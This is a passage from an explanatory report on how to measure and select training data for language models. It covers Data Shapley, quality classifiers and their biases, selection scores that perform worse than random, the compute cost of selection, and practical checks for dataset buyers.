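In their main tests, NASH chose better subsets than random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every size they tried. It also stayed ahead after they flipped some of the labels, a change that makes Data Shapley more effective. The results were not very sensitive to λ. However, they seem to have measured accuracy on the same validation questions that guided the selection, so part of the lead may not carry over to new questions. They also didn't compare NASH with methods designed for coverage, such as facility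 location, which handles duplicates without using Shapley values.

The experiments were small. The logistic regression experiments used pools of 200 training examples, and estimating the values from 500 random orders required up to 100,000 training runs. For language models, with pools of up to 25,000 examples, Tian and colleagues replaced the training runs with a mathematical approximation. Once the values are known, choosing 10,000 examples from 20,000 takes under a minute. Nearly all the computation goes into estimating the values, and nobody has yet shown that this is practical for a body of web text.

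### What a quality classifier measures

A quality classifier, such as the one Li and colleagues used for DCLM-Baseline, takes much less compute to run. It was trained to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web text, and many people assume that the text it keeps resembles that set.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first circulated as "The Data-Quality Illusion". They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and degrees of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the reference text than no filtering.

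The explanation lies in what the score measures. An ideal classifier's score is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

where the two probabilities describe how common a document like *x* is in the reference set and in the pool. Suppose worked science problems make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the pool, while general discussion makes up 30% of the reference set and 10% of the pool. The science problems score 0.95 and the discussion scores 0.75. A strict filter keeps only the science problems, although the reference set contains 15 times as much discussion.

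To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring part kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring part rose sharply. The highest-scoring part also most closely resembled the benchmark questions. So the filter helps on benchmarks because it selects text less like ordinary web text, and for most reference sets that text happens to be more like the benchmarks.

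They also report that filtered data can be better than the high-quality data the filter is meant to imitate. A model trained on filtered text scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on a large high-quality set. However, that high-quality set was itself the top 20% of the web pool according to an earlier classifier, and the filtered text was the top 1% according to a new one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second, stricter round of filtering helps, but weaker evidence that filtered web text can replace a large collection of carefully edited documents.

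A high score is therefore stronger evidence of data's value for certain benchmarks than for anything else. A buyer who wants a model to predict legal contracts can't assume that training on the web pages a contracts classifier scores highest will give the lowest loss on contracts.

Scores also depend on writing style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and two other classifiers responded more strongly. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents rose above a common cut-off. A seller paid according to such a score could therefore raise the price by rewriting the data. The higher scores might be partly deserved,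 since developers do rewrite poor text to improve it, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models to test this.

A large language model usually supplies the labels used to train these classifiers, and some of the error comes from those labels. Human readers following the same instructions scored 100 documents 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. These documents were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

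### Useful text below the cut-off

A classifier that combines many properties into one score can also underrate good data. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) studied a large web collection at Amazon that an ensemble of three classifiers had sorted into 200 quality levels. Production training normally draws mainly on the top level. The researchers labelled documents in the lower levels by more specific properties, including how much reasoning they contain and how quickly their information goes out of date.

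Their best filter kept documents that assume some education, involve at least moderate reasoning and will not go out of date. It kept 10.3% of the text in levels 191 to 199, which they call the middle tier. They also applied it to levels 150 to 190, which developers often discard. The table compares models trained on the filtered text with one trained on the unfiltered top level, after 56.6 billion tokens. It shows the difference in loss on the correct answers, so negative numbers are improvements.

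| Test | Filtered middle tier | Filtered lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −2.5% | about +18% |
| Minerva-Math (harder mathematics) | −10.9% | about +14% |
| HumanEval (programming) | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | −13.7% | −11.1% |

The filtered middle tier gave a loss nearly 4% higher than the top tier on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge. News and local information are of little use for mathematics, but some MMLU questions depend on them. The single quality score ranked the documents reasonably well for broad knowledge but poorly for programming.

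These results compare filtered text with unfiltered text. Removing time-sensitive documents from the top level improved that level too, so the best text there is probably still better than the best text further down. Varshney and colleagues also chose their filter using the same five tests they used to report its success, and lower loss doesn't always lead to more correct answers. Still, improvements of more than 10% on programming are large for text that the usual procedure would have left out.

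Labelling took fairly little compute. A language model with 32 billion parameters labelled 14 million documents, and the researchers then trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. The fastest had 73 million parameters and processed documents 50 times as quickly as the next smallest, with some loss of accuracy. It used only the beginning of each document, which is usually enough to tell whether the document is news.

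### Scores that lose to random selection

Before using any score, an appraiser should know whether it picks better data than chance. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared several scores by using each to choose 10,000 examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model. For each of seven tasks, they selected once from a pool of 200,000 examples and once from a pool of 5.8 million. The table shows the results averaged over the tasks.

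| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ (similarity to target examples, judged by the model to be trained) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Similarity to target examples, judged by a small separate model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, balanced between sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD (how little the question helps in predicting the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
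| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

With the larger pool, the best and worst sets of 10,000 examples were 20 points apart, a difference that counting examples could not reveal. But choosing examples by the wrong score gave worse results than choosing them at random. The three scores at the bottom of the table also did worse with the larger pool than with the smaller one, probably because a larger pool contains more of the unusual examples that these scores rank highly.

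The two methods that clearly beat random selection with the larger pool compare candidates with examples of the target task, while the three that did worse than random selection don't use the target. Using the target doesn't guarantee a clear improvement, however. Another similarity score, from a larger embedding model, averaged 41.6 with the larger pool, barely more than random selection.

### Charging for the measurement

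These comparisons give every method the same amount of training and ignore the cost of choosing the data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, set out what happens when both costs come from the same budget. Let a full training run cost 1. If a developer trains on a share α of the tokens, and selecting them costs ρ, the total is α + ρ. Selection therefore uses less compute than full training when

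ρ < 1 − α

Suppose the developer trains on a fifth of the tokens, so α = 0.2. If selection uses half as much compute as a full run, the total is 0.7 of a full run, a saving of 30%. If selection uses 0.9, the total is 1.1, which is more than training on everything. The break-even point is 0.8. The share α counts tokens processed, including repeats, so five passes over the selected fifth would raise α to 1, and any compute used for selection would push the total above that of a full run.

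Saving compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Choosing a random fifth of the data takes almost no compute and always satisfies the inequality. A more demanding test compares models that use the same total compute, including selection. A developer who uses 0.5 on selection and 0.2 on training could instead have trained on a random 70% of the tokens, which is 3.5 times as many. The selected data have to be good enough to make up for having fewer tokens.

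The compute needed to calculate a score depends mainly on the model used. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) estimates this compute in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on an example without training. Training on an example takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so we can convert these estimates into values of ρ for a full run of one epoch.

| Type of score | Forward passes per example | ρ if the scoring model is as large as the trained model | ρ if it is a tenth of the size |
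|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words with target examples | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Perplexity | About 1 | About 0.33 | About 0.03 |
| Gradients | About 3 | About 1 | About 0.1 |

Scoring data by gradients from a full-size model takes as much compute as a whole epoch of training, so it can never save compute in a single one-epoch run. Scoring it by similarity with a small embedding model takes little more compute than matching words.

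Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to see which data-selection scores were worth the compute they used. With equal training, the scores that used more compute chose better data. When selection and training shared a compute budget, matching words or comparing embeddings usually gave the better model. Perplexity became worthwhile when the trained model was about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradients when it was about 10 times as large. These ratios come from curves that Yin and Rush fitted to smaller models and then checked, so the ratios may differ for other tasks.

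A score that takes a lot of compute can also be worth using when it selects a large dataset. RDS+ has to process the whole pool whether it selects 10,000 examples or a million. Ivison and colleagues found that, with the compute for selection included, it beat balanced random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Using the same computation for several tasks also makes such a score more worthwhile. In Yin and Rush's experiments, gradient scores from a model with 7 billion parameters became competitive when the same gradients served 10 tasks, and moved ahead at 20.

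Luo and colleagues also discuss two methods for pretraining language models. D4 removes near-duplicates and selects different kinds of text. It took about 890 GPU hours to compute and saved about 4,300 in training, a net saving of about 3,400. MATES updates its scores while the model trains. For a model with a billion parameters, selection took 11.5% of the compute, and the whole run matched the results of random selection with 43.3% as much compute.

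For a prospective buyer of a dataset, a measurement that uses more compute than it saves in training can still be worthwhile if it prevents an expensive purchase of useless data. The inequality matters most to developers who already own the pool and could train on more of it instead of measuring it.

### Checks for an appraiser

A buyer should begin by removing duplicates, both within each dataset and between the dataset and whatever the buyer already holds. This makes the count more informative, since a seller's 50 billion tokens may include only 20 billion distinct ones. It also prevents Data Shapley's mistake in the example with A, A′ and B, because removing A′ leaves only the right two examples. Removing near-duplicates requires some care, because a loose definition can merge documents that differ in ways that matter. The buyer should also remove any copies of the test questions.

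If a seller charges more for a selected part of a collection, or a developer wants to select data with a new score, the selection should be compared with random subsets of the same collection. The subsets should match it in number of tokens, since examples vary in length. Using several random subsets shows how much results vary by chance. If the selection doesn't clearly beat them, there is no reason to pay extra for it or use the score. To compare two sellers, the buyer can draw equal-sized random samples from each seller's data.

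Training small models on these samples is the most direct measurement that most buyers can afford. In *DataDecide*, small runs with about 2% of the larger runs' compute identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time. The buyer should use at least two training budgets, because a strictly filtered dataset can lead in a short run and fall behind in a long one. A lead that stays steady or grows from the smaller budget to the larger is more likely to hold in the full run. If the lead shrinks, the buyer needs a third, larger budget before deciding. The small runs should also repeat their samples about as many times as the full run would repeat the dataset, or the results won't reflect any harm from repetition.

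If the smaller budget is 0.25% of the full run and the larger is 1%, testing two datasets at both budgets, with three random seeds each, would take 7.5% of the full run's compute. That is less than a quarter of the compute needed to calculate the perplexity of every example with a full-size model. Varshney and colleagues found that the ranking of their datasets at 42.8 billion tokens also held in runs of 13.8 billion to 56.6 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but the longest run was only about four times the length of the shortest, and many buyers will need to predict results at a much larger scale.

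The test should use examples from the buyer's own task. In the Amazon experiments, the same filtered text was better than the top level for programming and worse for general knowledge, so a buyer who relied on an average over standard benchmarks could have chosen the wrong data for either purpose. A few hundred real examples may be more useful than a large benchmark on another subject, though small differences will be hard to detect with so few. If a seller won't release the data before a sale, the two sides can run the comparison on the seller's computers or use an encrypted appraisal like the ones tested on hospital records.

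Luo and colleagues recommend keeping the final test examples out of every earlier step, including choosing the score and tuning the training settings. A buyer who has tried twenty filters on one set of questions needs a fresh set to evaluate the best one, because the best of twenty results is usually partly due to luck.
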